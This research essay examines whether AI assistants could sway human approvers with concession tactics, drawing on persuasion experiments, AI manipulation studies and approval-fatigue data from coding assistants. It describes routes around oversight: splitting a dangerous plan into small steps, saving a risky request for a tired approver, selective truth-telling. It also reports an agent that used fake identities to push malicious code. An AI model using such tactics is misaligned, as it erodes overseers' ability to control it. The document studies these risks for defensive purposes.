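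Burger and Caputo consider it a strength that most low-ball studies took place in everyday settings, on people who did not know they were in an experiment. These participants had no particular reason to be suspicious, whereas suspicion is part of an overseer's job. The participants also heard only one or two requests, from a stranger they would probably never meet again, while an overseer may answer the same assistant a hundred times in a week.

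The stakes were also low. People who mistakenly agreed to a request lost a few dollars, had to get up early or ended up with an ugly sign in the garden, and they bore most of the consequences themselves. An approver who wrongly grants access to a password file may expose thousands of other people and have to explain the decision afterwards. That could make the approver more careful, or more reluctant to admit that an earlier approval was a mistake, and we can't tell which from experiments with two-dollar donations.

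## Do people yield to such requests when an AI makes them?

Perhaps they do, but the few direct tests are inconclusive. In one chatbot experiment, a small request seemed to make people more likely to grant a larger one, but the advantage disappears once people who refused the small request are counted. A robot that tried door-in-the-face recruited slightly fewer helpers than it did by asking directly. The evidence that AI can change what people believe and do is much stronger, but it comes from experiments that did not vary the order of requests. None of the evidence below comes from attempts to persuade overseers. In most of it, software or a robot tries to persuade customers, passers-by or paid research participants.

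### A chatbot asks for feedback

*AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2020) tested the foot-in-the-door technique with an online banking chatbot. Participants were recruited through Facebook groups, with a raffle for three €20 vouchers, and told to ask the chatbot whether a debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked some participants only the target request, which was to fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire about the conversation. It asked the others to rate the conversation from one to five stars before making the same request.

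The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. The plain version dealt with the question and little else. The human-like version greeted people, called itself Alex, wrote in the first person, asked how they were, and tailored its replies to what they said. The analysis included 153 people.

| Chatbot | Agreed when asked directly | Agreed after giving a star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
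| Human-like | 84% | 95% |

After adjusting for age, gender and several attitudes, Adam and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 2.5 for the small request, somewhat higher than the foot-in-the-door average for human requesters.

The researchers excluded the 22 people who declined to give a star rating, as earlier foot-in-the-door studies had done. But only people who heard this small request could decline it, so the direct-request control group still included its least cooperative members.

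Adam and colleagues don't report the size of each group, so nobody can correct the figures exactly from the article. But their regression statistics imply that 120 of the 153 people agreed, and this total and the four percentages together allow an estimate. Suppose that 87 people heard the small request and 88 did not. Leaving out the 22 reduces the 87 to 65, and the published percentages then fit about 57 agreements among those 65 and 63 among the 88:

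- 22 people left out: 57/65 ≈ 88 per cent after the small request, 63/88 ≈ 72 per cent when asked directly
- 22 people counted as refusals: 57/87 ≈ 66 per cent after the small request, 72 per cent when asked directly

Other plausible group sizes give compliance rates of 61 to 68 per cent after the small request and 70 to 75 per cent without it. The tactic no longer shows an advantage, but a six-point deficit could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that it backfired.

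Counting all 22 as refusals is harsh, because it is apparently unknown whether they would have agreed to the questionnaire, but it isn't unreasonable. In Freedman and Fraser's household-inventory experiment, nobody who refused the soap questions later agreed to the larger request. With the group sizes above, five or six of the 22 would have had to agree to the questionnaire to bring the two groups level.

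The researchers also removed 97 people, over a third of those who finished, because they failed at least one check on what the chatbot had done. In one check, people had to say whether it had requested feedback twice, and in another, whether it had given its name or asked how they were. The right answers differed between groups, so the checks may have removed different kinds of people from each, which recalculating the results can't correct. The study also measured only verbal compliance, because the chat ended at the same point whether people said yes or no.

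The difference between the two chatbots is more convincing. When they asked directly, 63 per cent of people said yes to the plain one and 84 per cent to the human-like one, and the 22 missing people don't affect this comparison. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the target request, because the human-like chatbot asked for help improving itself, while the plain one asked for help improving the interaction in general. Still, if the result carries over to approvers, an assistant's friendly manner could matter more than the order of its requests.

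### A robot asks for two years

In *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*, Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023) adapted the zoo experiment for a humanoid robot. They placed it in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany, and invited passers-by to talk to it. The robot said it was recruiting unpaid helpers to explain German culture to international students. It asked 53 people to help for two hours a week for two years and, if they said no, to help at a single two-hour event. It asked another 49 only about the single event.

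To the researchers' surprise, 13 of the 53 agreed to the two years. Of the 40 who refused, nine agreed to the single event. In the control group, which was asked directly for the single event, 25 of 49 agreed.

| How the researchers count | Large request first | Single event only |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who agreed to either request | 22 of 53 (41.5%) | 25 of 49 (51.0%) |
| Only people who refused the two years | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 25 of 49 (51.0%) |

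Earlier door-in-the-face studies looked only at people who refused the large request. If the researchers had done the same, they would have found that the tactic cut compliance by more than half. They rightly distrusted that figure because it leaves out the most willing quarter of the group. This exclusion hardly mattered in the zoo experiments, since few or no people accepted the large request.

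Across all participants, the tactic did 9.5 points worse, and a difference that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 29 points to a gain of about 10. That range includes the average gain of about eight points when people use door-in-the-face, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the tactic works for robots.

The study also departed from the usual conditions in ways that make a null result less informative. A quarter of the people never refused the large request. The robot told them to say yes if they could imagine helping "in principle", which committed them to very little. They had stopped to try out a talking robot, so some may have treated the exchange as a demonstration. The robot used no AI and spoke from a script.

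Other robot experiments have had mixed results. Büttner and colleagues report that Lee and Liang found a strong foot-in-the-door effect with a robot, and that it didn't depend on how credible or competent the robot seemed. If so, agreeing to an assistant's small request might make people more likely to agree to a larger one even when the assistant has just made an obvious mistake.

In *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues, 2016), a robot playing rock-paper-scissors with people asked them for a small favour and offered some of them extra money for it. When the robot later asked for help with another task, the people it had offered to pay helped less. The researchers thought that some participants might have mistaken the bribe for a malfunction. Self-perception theory could also explain the result, since payment removed the foot-in-the-door effect in the 1979 pedestrian-safety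 interviews. But both groups heard the small request, so the experiment didn't test whether that request raised later compliance.

### Requests on a screen

Websites used these sequences before chatbots did. *Fund-Raising on the Web* (Guéguen and Jacob, 2001) reports an experiment in which 1,008 people from email lists were invited to visit a humanitarian organisation's site. Some were asked to sign a petition before they saw the donation request, and others went directly to the donation request. For door-in-the-face, Jordan cites Guéguen's web experiment and one that Eastwick and Gardner ran in a virtual world in 2009. These experiments are thin evidence that the tactics work on a screen, given the doubts about some of Guéguen's other data and the weak foot-in-the-door result on Cyclopath.

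In these settings the request appears on a screen, but it still comes from a charity, a community or another person. A donor who signs a petition and then gives money may want to appear consistent to the charity. These experiments therefore show at most that the order of requests can influence people who don't see or hear the requester. Only the chatbot and robot studies test whether people respond the same way when software makes the request.

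Few trials, if any, have used a modern language model as the requester. Researchers, including Jordan, have more often made the requests to language models. None of the studies of modern models described below compares a series of requests with a direct-request control.

### Why would anyone feel obliged to software?

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people treat computers as social actors. In their account, people respond socially to language, turn-taking and responsiveness out of habit, because these have always come from other people. They do so even when they know that a machine has no feelings. Adam and colleagues recount that a few human-like cues were enough for people to be polite to computers, respond to their flattery and apply gender stereotypes to them. In the banking experiment, the human-like chatbot increased people's sense of dealing with someone, which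 statistically accounted for much of its advantage.

Adding more human cues can also make people resist. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) describes a laboratory experiment that compared an artificial agent, a robot with a speaking face and blinking eyes, and a robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with feeling. The most expressive robot provoked the most reactance, especially among people who felt involved in the task. An approver responsible for a project is presumably more involved than a customer asking about a debit card, so the warmth that made the chatbot's request easier to accept could make an assistant's request feel pushy.

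Familiarity could also weaken these responses. Adam and colleagues warned that people might respond differently once they were used to chatbots. An approver who works with an assistant all day may stop thinking of it as a person, or may grow attached to it.

Some of these tactics depend less than others on a social partner. If foot-in-the-door works through self-perception, the requester hardly matters. Adam and colleagues expected the tactic to work better on people who felt more strongly that they were dealing with someone, but found no reliable sign of this. They concluded that people stayed consistent for their own sake, not the chatbot's. This is plausible, but the effect it explains may not exist, and with 153 participants they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

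Door-in-the-face is more likely to lose its effect when an AI uses it, if the tactic works through reciprocal concessions. An assistant that asks for the whole server and settles for one project has given up nothing it will miss. The refusal doesn't embarrass it, and it loses nothing by asking for the server again a minute later. An approver who keeps this in mind has little reason to return the concession or to feel guilty about refusing.

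This argument is only partly reassuring, however, because perceptual contrast doesn't require the requester to sacrifice anything. Miller and colleagues' telephone experiment suggests that the sacrifice may matter little even when the requester is human.

People can reciprocate a machine's help even when the machine loses nothing by giving it. Büttner and colleagues describe an experiment by B. J. Fogg in which 76 people completed a task with one of two virtual agents, one more helpful than the other. The agent then asked for help creating a colour palette, and people who had worked with the more helpful agent were willing to spend more time on it. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people reciprocated with robots and with humans, although people preferred to cooperate with humans.

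This suggests that any debt an approver feels may come more from the work an assistant has done than from the demands it has dropped. If people reciprocate with software as Fogg's participants did, they could be more willing to grant a request from an assistant that has spent the morning fixing their program, even if it has made no earlier requests. This would be neither foot-in-the-door nor door-in-the-face, so a trial of either tactic would need to give both groups the same amount of help to keep this effect from influencing the results.

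### How often a model manipulates, and how far people move

The largest experiments on AI manipulation are the nine that Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro model and covered public policy, personal finance and health. In each, participants gave their opinion on an issue, such as a policy or a choice between two investment funds. They then either discussed it with the model or read cards, both of which were one-sided, and gave their opinion again.

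The model received a hidden goal and one of two sets of instructions. One set told it to pursue the goal using manipulative techniques. The other did not tell it to manipulate, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Comparing the two shows how the model's behavior differs when it is told to manipulate people rather than just to achieve the goal.

For the public-policy conversations, the researchers used a second language model to count how often the first model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. The cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers had first checked the second model's judgement against human ratings.

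When the AI was instructed to manipulate, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained a cue, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. The second figure understates how many people met a cue, because every participant received at least five replies. If cues occurred at random, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be 1 − 0.912⁵, or about 37 per cent. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would make the true share of people affected smaller than that.

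How far people changed is a separate matter, and it varied by subject. The researchers recorded opinions and two kinds of action. In the policy studies, for example, people could sign a petition and give up part of a $3 bonus to a non-profit organisation. (The researchers had invented it, and told participants afterwards.)

| Subject | Change of opinion | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
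|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More with the model than with the cards | More signed a petition | No reliable difference |
| Finance | More with the model | No reliable difference in seeking advice | More staked a bonus on their choice |
| Health | Mixed | No reliable difference in seeking advice | No reliable difference in buying a trial supply |

On health, the model instructed to manipulate reversed more people's opinions than the cards did. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing opinions. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, and the health cards were unusually persuasive.

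The share of replies with a manipulative cue more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but in most comparisons the instruction didn't make the model reliably more effective. The exceptions were finance, where the instructed model strengthened more opinions, and health, where it reversed more. So an approver can't judge how dangerous a conversation is by counting the cues, because a model that uses few may be as influential as one that uses many.

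People were less likely to move in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it raised doubts about their surroundings or maligned others. These are only correlations, and a model may have appealed to fear because the person was already resisting. The result for guilt contrasts with Terrier and colleagues' door-in-the-face experiment, where a reproachful sentence from a charity volunteer increased compliance. Guilt may work less well when the reproach comes from a machine, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to support that conclusion.

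The eight cues are also poorly suited to detecting concession tactics. An assistant that asks for one folder, then another, then the whole project may never use a threat, flattery or a false statement, so its replies would contain none of the cues. A low-ball might count as a false promise if the judge could see that the assistant knew the original terms wouldn't last. Akbulut and colleagues examined single replies, but detecting these tactics would require examining the sequence of requests across a conversation.

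Participants in India also behaved differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, they made more commitments of both kinds, even though their opinions strengthened less. A company's test of approvers in one country may therefore not apply to its approvers in others.

### AI against human persuaders

The cards are an easy comparison because few people feel pressured by a card. Human persuaders are a harder one, and recent models have done well against them. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Schoenegger and others in which models were more persuasive than people who earned a bonus for persuading. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, cite a 2026 study by Hackenburg and others with a similar result against human experts.

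Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether a model needs to understand its listener to persuade them. In their game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the listener is missing four of them.

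The researchers designed the games so that a listener who learned everything would reject the persuader's proposal. The listener would choose it only after learning two particular facts and not the others. To win, the persuader had to tell the truth selectively and leave the listener less informed than they could have been. In some games, the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued; in others, the persuader had to ask.

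OpenAI's o3 model and human persuaders first tried to persuade a program that responded only to relevant facts. The model excelled when it could see the listener's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance when it had to find them out. Humans did moderately well in both cases. The researchers then replaced the program with people, who played an assigned role in one experiment and acted on their own opinions in another. o3 did better than the human persuaders with these listeners, and its advantage was statistically significant when it could see their knowledge and values.

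So o3 could persuade people without showing that it could work out what they were thinking. Moore and colleagues suggest that it relied on rhetoric, which worked on people but not on the program. This matters for concession tactics because an assistant doesn't need to work out what its approver is thinking to make a small request before a larger one. Choosing the right first request would take some skill, but the basic routine is the same for everyone.

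On the other hand, o3 failed at conversations in which a persuader has to ask questions, remember the answers and use them several turns later. A model with that weakness might struggle to plan a long series of requests around a particular approver. Newer models may not share this weakness, since o3 was already old when the results appeared in 2026.

Skill at persuasion is also different from skill at concession tactics. Akbulut and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and others in which a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts it offered, and much less on its size or on tailoring the message to the person. A long, factual argument can mislead by omission, as in Moore's game, but it addresses the merits of a single request. The evidence that models out-argue people is therefore a reason to expect that approvers will sometimes grant requests they should refuse,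 but it doesn't show how much an earlier request would increase the chance of approval.

Outside these experiments, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Levy and colleagues surveyed experts, who disagreed widely about the situations in which AI persuasion would most weaken human control.

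### The missing trial

An experiment could test this directly by having an AI make the same final request, word for word, to approvers who have heard earlier requests from it and to approvers who have not. The approvers should be people who review such requests as part of their work. For example, a coding assistant could ask for permission to change files in the whole project. Some approvers would hear only that request, some would first have granted it permission to read one folder, and some would first have refused it full control of the server.

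Random assignment alone does not make the comparison fair, because an approver who has already dealt with four requests knows the project and the assistant better than one who has dealt with none. The direct-request control group should therefore spend as long with the assistant, see the same work and receive the same help, but hear no earlier request. Freedman and Fraser included a telephone call without a request for the same reason. The analysis should count all approvers in the group they were assigned to, including those who refuse the first folder or hand over the server. Otherwise, it will repeat the problems of the chatbot and robot experiments.

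It would also help to test both target requests that a careful approver should grant and ones they should refuse. If an earlier yes raises approval only for justified requests, the approver may simply have learned to trust a competent assistant. Organisations should worry about a sequence effect that raises approval for unjustified requests, such as access to a folder of passwords that the task doesn't need.

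The figures below are the numbers of people such a trial would need for a four-in-five chance of detecting each difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They use the common scale, on which 30 in 100 approvers grant a direct request.

| Difference to detect | Approvers in each group |
|---|---|
| From 30% to 51% (the low-ball average) | about 80 |
| From 30% to 38.5% (an odds ratio of 1.46, for door-in-the-face) | about 490 |
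| From 30% to exactly 38% | about 550 |
| From 5% to 7.1% (the same odds ratio, for a permission rarely granted) | about 2,000 |

A difference of half a percentage point changes the required sample size by about 60 people per group, so a trial planned around a round figure can easily be too small. The last row is the hardest to deal with, because the permissions that approvers seldom grant are often the dangerous ones. A low-ball trial would be the cheapest to start with, although the published average may be too high.

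Testing whether people resist an AI more than they resist a person requires an even larger experiment. It needs four groups, one for each combination of requester (human or AI) and earlier request (made or not made). Suppose the tactic raises compliance from 30 to 38 per cent for a human requester and has no effect for an AI. Detecting that difference would take about 1,060 approvers in each group, or more than 4,200 in total. Most organisations don't have that many, and even a large technology company might hesitate to take them away from their work.

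Researchers could use fewer approvers by giving each one several unrelated projects, some with earlier requests and some without. But a tactic used in one project might influence the approver's decisions in the next, or make the approver suspicious of all the projects.

A scripted assistant would be best for measuring the effect on approvers, because it keeps the final request the same. To find out whether models use such sequences of requests by themselves, researchers need to give an unscripted model a task and record what it asks for and in what order. They should make the two measurements separately, as Akbulut and colleagues did in their studies.

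Companies that use coding assistants have logs of thousands of approvals, but these logs cannot show whether earlier approvals make people more likely to grant later requests. An assistant that has received access to four folders is usually working on something that needs a fifth, so approvers would grant the fifth request more often than a first one even if the earlier approvals had no influence on them. Only random assignment can separate that influence from the assistant's need for access.

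## Does the work of an overseer expose people to these tactics?

An overseer's work does expose people to these tactics to some extent, approvers more than evaluators or monitors. Someone who approves a coding assistant's actions gets many small requests in quick succession from one requester, and some of the tactics work best under those conditions. Auditors, whose job is to be sceptical, also seem to go easier on clients who have made concessions first. The audit experiments involve only people. The figures on approvals come from people overseeing an AI, but nobody collected them to test a concession tactic.

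### How closely the work matches the experiments

The table compares the three jobs on five conditions that helped the tactics in experiments. "Observed" means published documentation or data on AI oversight supports the entry. "Inferred" means the entry follows only from what the job usually involves.

| Condition | Tactics it helps | Evaluator | Monitor | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuing requester | Door-in-the-face, low-ball | Partial match: one model, but many separate tests (inferred) | Weak: alerts from many sessions (inferred) | Strong: one assistant all session (observed) |
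| No delay between requests | Door-in-the-face | Strong in a live test (inferred) | Weak: reads logs afterwards (inferred) | Strong: dozens of prompts in a session (observed) |
| A cause that seems worthwhile | Foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face | Weak: has no stake in the model passing (inferred) | Weak: gains only a shorter queue (inferred) | Partial: wants the project finished (inferred) |
| Agreement in public | Low-ball | Partial: the mark goes into a report (inferred) | Partial: the closed alert stays on record (inferred) | Partial: a logged click that nobody hears (inferred) |
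| Small steps | Foot-in-the-door, low-ball | Partial: a hint, then more time (inferred) | Partial: one alert after another (inferred) | Strong: a prompt for each action (observed) |

The observed entries all concern Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product's default settings required approval for every file write and shell command (an instruction to the operating system). In August 2026, Anthropic began using an automated check for most of these decisions on several of its plans, so many users now see far fewer prompts.

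No tactic fits the approver's work perfectly, but door-in-the-face comes closest because the same assistant can make a smaller request seconds after a refusal. Foot-in-the-door doesn't need the same requester, and Burger's review found it weaker when the same person makes the second request immediately. The low-ball suits a requester who stays around to revise the terms, but clicking to approve is a weaker commitment than saying yes in person.

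These tactics are hard to use on a monitor who reads yesterday's logs. The system isn't present when the monitor refuses, so it can't respond with a milder request. Monitors are more exposed to accumulation, because they close alerts one at a time and may never review the closed alerts together.

Unlike the passers-by in the experiments, approvers also have a stake in agreeing, because a refusal may stop their own project. This raises the approval rate regardless of the order of the requests.

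### Reasons to expect less

Most of the experiments asked people to do a stranger a favour and gave them no standard for the right answer. An overseer is paid to decide, often has written criteria, and may expect to refuse requests. Payment removed the foot-in-the-door effect in the pedestrian-safety interviews. A person who refuses requests all day also has little reason to feel guilty about refusing one more.

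How much this protects an overseer depends on the job. An evaluator who spends all morning marking answers wrong expects to refuse. Users of Claude Code refuse only about 3% of permission requests, so they presumably expect to agree.

Written criteria help most when they leave the approver nothing to judge. If a rule forbids opening password files, there is no judgment for an earlier request to influence. But if the rule is to grant "the access the task needs", the approver has to decide what the task needs, and the assistant is often the one explaining that.

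The tactics barely increase approval of routine commands, since an odds ratio of 1.46 raises it only from 97 in 100 to about 98.

### Auditors and clients

Company auditors are a useful comparison because, like overseers of AI, they earn a salary, work to written standards and expect to find mistakes. When they find an error in a client's accounts, they propose a correction, called an adjustment, and the client's managers may negotiate over it.

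Messier, Robertson and Simon (2015), in *The effects of client management concessions and ingratiation attempts on auditors' trust*, tested whether managers could get smaller audit adjustments by conceding early. The relatively inexperienced auditors in the study trusted a manager more and proposed smaller adjustments overall when the manager conceded the first potential adjustment.

The manager accepted a correction instead of retreating from an inflated demand, so this isn't quite door-in-the-face. The extra trust isn't obviously a mistake, because a manager who admits one error may be more honest about the others. But a manager who knew about the effect could give up a small point to protect a large one. An AI assistant might do the same by cheerfully accepting an approver's first objection. Hatfield, Houston and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Magnitude of Audit Difference and Prior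 Client Concessions*, think auditors probably don't suspect that a client's earlier concession can influence the accounts they audit.

More experience may not be enough to protect overseers. The highly experienced auditors in *Pressures on Audit Partner's Negotiation Strategy and Decision Making* generally resisted explicit pressure to accept a client's aggressive accounting, but they were more likely to accept it when the pressure was subtle. A concession is a very subtle form of pressure, so it could sway an overseer who would have resisted a threat.

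Auditors use concession tactics too. Sanchez, Agoglia and Hatfield (2007), in *The effect of auditors' use of a reciprocity-based strategy on auditor-client negotiations*, studied auditors who point out trivial errors to the client and then waive them, hoping the client will accept the serious corrections in return. Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez (2008), in *Client Characteristics and the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors*, found that auditors were more likely to do this when the client bargained competitively and seemed likely to leave. The strategy could lead to more conservative accounts, so a concession tactic can serve oversight as well as undermine it. An approver would have less use for it, because there is little reason to expect an AI assistant to feel indebted.

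*Interactive Auditor-Client Negotiations* (Hatfield, Mullis and Trotman, 2022) is the audit study closest to the problem of accumulation. The researchers paired audit partners with financial officers and had them negotiate online over corrections to errors. Some of the errors had built up because auditors had let earlier ones pass. Auditors felt partly to blame for these and agreed to smaller corrections.

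An approver who grants ten harmless-looking permissions and then discovers that together they are dangerous is in a similar position. Ferguson and colleagues found that people who know they have done wrong tend to do more good afterwards, but these auditors settled for less than a full correction. Perhaps they held back because a full correction would have drawn attention to their earlier leniency. A new reviewer would not have that reason to hold back, which is one argument for rotating inspectors.

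Auditors differ from an AI's overseers because the client pays the audit firm and can replace it, whereas a coding assistant can't dismiss its approver. An auditor who concedes may therefore be trying to keep the contract.

### Misconduct that grows slowly

A monitor could also miss bad behaviour because it worsens gradually. The best-known experiments on this, in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), no longer offer much support for the idea.

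In the first experiment, 76 people played an "approver" who looked at 16 photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To accept an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. The jar always held about $10. For half of the approvers, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same estimates, approvers accepted 52 per cent of them after the gradual rise and 24 per cent after the jump.

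Approvers stood to gain or lose little on average by lying. They earned 4 per cent of each estimate they accepted and nothing for those they rejected. There was a one-in-ten chance of a check, which cost them $5 if the estimate was too far out. Accepting a false $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents and cost them 50 cents on average. Because these amounts were so close, a slight doubt about how much was in the jar could determine whether an approver accepted the estimate.

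A second experiment suggested that the gradual rise did create such doubt. People's own estimates averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise, against $10.23 after a sudden jump. The paper mistakenly reports a test on 200 approval decisions for this experiment, though 74 people making two decisions each would give 148. With the right number, the gap would still be much larger than chance would usually produce.

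The gradual group in the first experiment had also seen seven estimates outside the 10 per cent limit before the $14 rounds began, and the other group had seen none. Some of the difference between the groups could come from getting used to false estimates, whether or not the errors grew gradually.

The more serious problem is that the result has not held up. Many Co-Authors, a project by six researchers who had published with Francesca Gino, collects information about the data behind her joint papers. Max Bazerman told the project that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the 2009 paper and that he had never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims.

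FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s* lists a 2025 replication by Fong and colleagues of the first jar experiment, which may be the replication Bazerman describes. The one he describes wasn't fully independent because one of the original authors took part, but that author had no obvious reason to want his own finding to fail.

In June 2023 Harvard University placed Gino on leave and asked journals to retract four of her other papers over concerns about data tampering. She denies wrongdoing and sued the university. The journals soon retracted all four or began to, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research, the Many Co-Authors Project Could Provide Clarity*. Those retractions don't show that anything was wrong with the 2009 data, so the failed replication is the better reason to set the result aside.

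In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) studied whether small violations lead to large ones. They gave auditors a case in which a financial executive either had or had not broken a minor rule before deciding whether to overstate earnings. The minor violation did not change the auditors' ratings of fraud risk. The researchers also put 134 controllers and executive MBAs in the executive's position. Those who had broken the minor rule were no more likely to misreport, and under an unpleasant finance chief they were less likely to, which suggests the auditors were right not to treat the minor violation as a warning sign.

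Research on people's own misconduct is divided. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated about twice as much when the opportunities grew gradually. PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) reports four other studies in which people were more likely to pay a bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they worked up to it. Neither result is about people judging someone else's behaviour. Monitors may plausibly overlook slow change, but these experiments give little reason to be confident that they do.

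### How often people approve an agent's requests

Users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to an early Anthropic figure reported in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. Users may have become less careful, but Claude Code may also have been proposing fewer commands that deserved a refusal.

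Experience changes how people oversee the assistant. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the assistant run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with at least 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in.

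The study, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may have been adjusting the settings to their taste. A selection effect is also a concern, because people still using a coding assistant after 750 sessions are presumably those who found it reliable, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

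Many users have stopped answering permission prompts one by one. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62 per cent had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

That button makes the ordinary prompt look a little like foot-in-the-door. The small request is to run one command, and the large one, shown on the same screen every time, is to stop asking for approval. A user who has approved thirty commands may find it natural to click the button. But clicking also spares the user many tedious prompts, and we can't tell from the published figures whether the earlier approvals influenced the decision in any other way.

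### Fatigue, habit and persuasion

If nearly all of an assistant's requests are harmless, approving 97 per cent of them could be right. To find out whether people are really reviewing the requests, researchers have to include one that the reviewers should refuse.

Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through the session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

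That means approvals rose from 83 to 95 per cent, an odds ratio of about 3.9. The low-ball has the highest average odds ratio of the three tactics, at 2.41. So a long session may do more to get a bad request approved than a clever order of requests. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had reached 50 prompts or whether it timed the dangerous command at random. Testers who hurried would have seen more prompts and might have missed the command anyway.

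Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic was also using the results to justify taking these decisions away from users. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6 per cent is so low that the true rate could be much higher and human review would still look unreliable.

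Fatigue, habit and persuasion can all lead an overseer to approve a request carelessly. A tired approver should recover after a rest. An approver acting from habit may be fully alert but has learned that the answer is always yes, and a rest probably won't change that. If a sequence of requests is persuading the approver, the effect should depend on the earlier requests themselves. If it works through commitment, it should be strongest when the new request continues the earlier ones. If it works because the approver feels indebted for a concession, it should be weaker when the new request comes from a different requester.

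Anthropic's dangerous command was unrelated to anything the testers had approved before, so fatigue or habit fits the decline better than commitment does. But habit and tactic are not clearly distinct. Fifty approvals in a row might work like the run of yes answers in the French street survey, and the testers' results don't rule this out.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving three groups of approvers the same final request. One group would first approve fifty requests that lead up to it, another would first approve fifty unrelated requests from a different assistant, and the third would see only the final request. The difference in approval rates between the second and third groups would measure the combined effect of fatigue and habit, and any further increase in the first group would come from the connection between the requests.

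An assistant could take advantage of a tired approver without using a concession tactic, by holding back a risky request until the fiftieth prompt. That would be manipulation, but an honest assistant on a long job could also make a risky request that late without planning to.

### Eight steps

Suppose a reviewer would approve a certain plan only 5 per cent of the time if it came as a single request. An assistant divides it into eight steps, and the reviewer approves each step 90 per cent of the time. The danger may lie only in the combination, as with the ten folders. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any plan of this kind:

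- no sequence effect: 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43
- odds of approving one step: 0.9/0.1 = 9
- the same odds multiplied by 1.46: 13.14, which is a probability of 13.14/14.14 ≈ 0.9293
- with a sequence effect at every step: 0.9293⁸ ≈ 0.56

Dividing the plan raises its chance of approval from 5 to 43 per cent without persuading anyone. The sequence effect adds another 13 points. Most of the increase in this example comes from dividing the plan, so an organisation that trained its reviewers to resist every tactic would still approve it 43 per cent of the time.

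Both results assume that the reviewer's answers are independent, so that knowing whether one step was approved doesn't help predict whether the next will be. That is unlikely to be true, and the total depends heavily on how the answers are related.

| Assumption | All eight steps approved |
|---|---|
| Independent answers, 90% at each step | 43% |
| Odds 1.46 times higher at every step | 56% |
| The same, except at the first step, which has no request before it | 54% |
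| Odds doubled at every step (the foot-in-the-door average under the best conditions) | 65% |
| Half of reviewers approve 98% of steps and half approve 82% | 53% |
| The reviewer grows wary: 90% for four steps, then 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% | 11% |
| The assistant repeats each refused step once, and the new answer is independent | 92% |
| The assistant repeats each refused step once, and one refusal in sixteen turns into a yes | 45% |

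If some reviewers are lenient and others strict, the share of eight-step plans that pass can rise from 43 to 53 per cent, even if the average reviewer still approves 90 per cent of steps and no reviewer's answer affects their next one. The share rises because the lenient reviewers let most plans through. An organisation that found more than 43 per cent of its eight-step plans passing could easily mistake this for a sequence effect, in which approving one step makes a reviewer more likely to approve the next.

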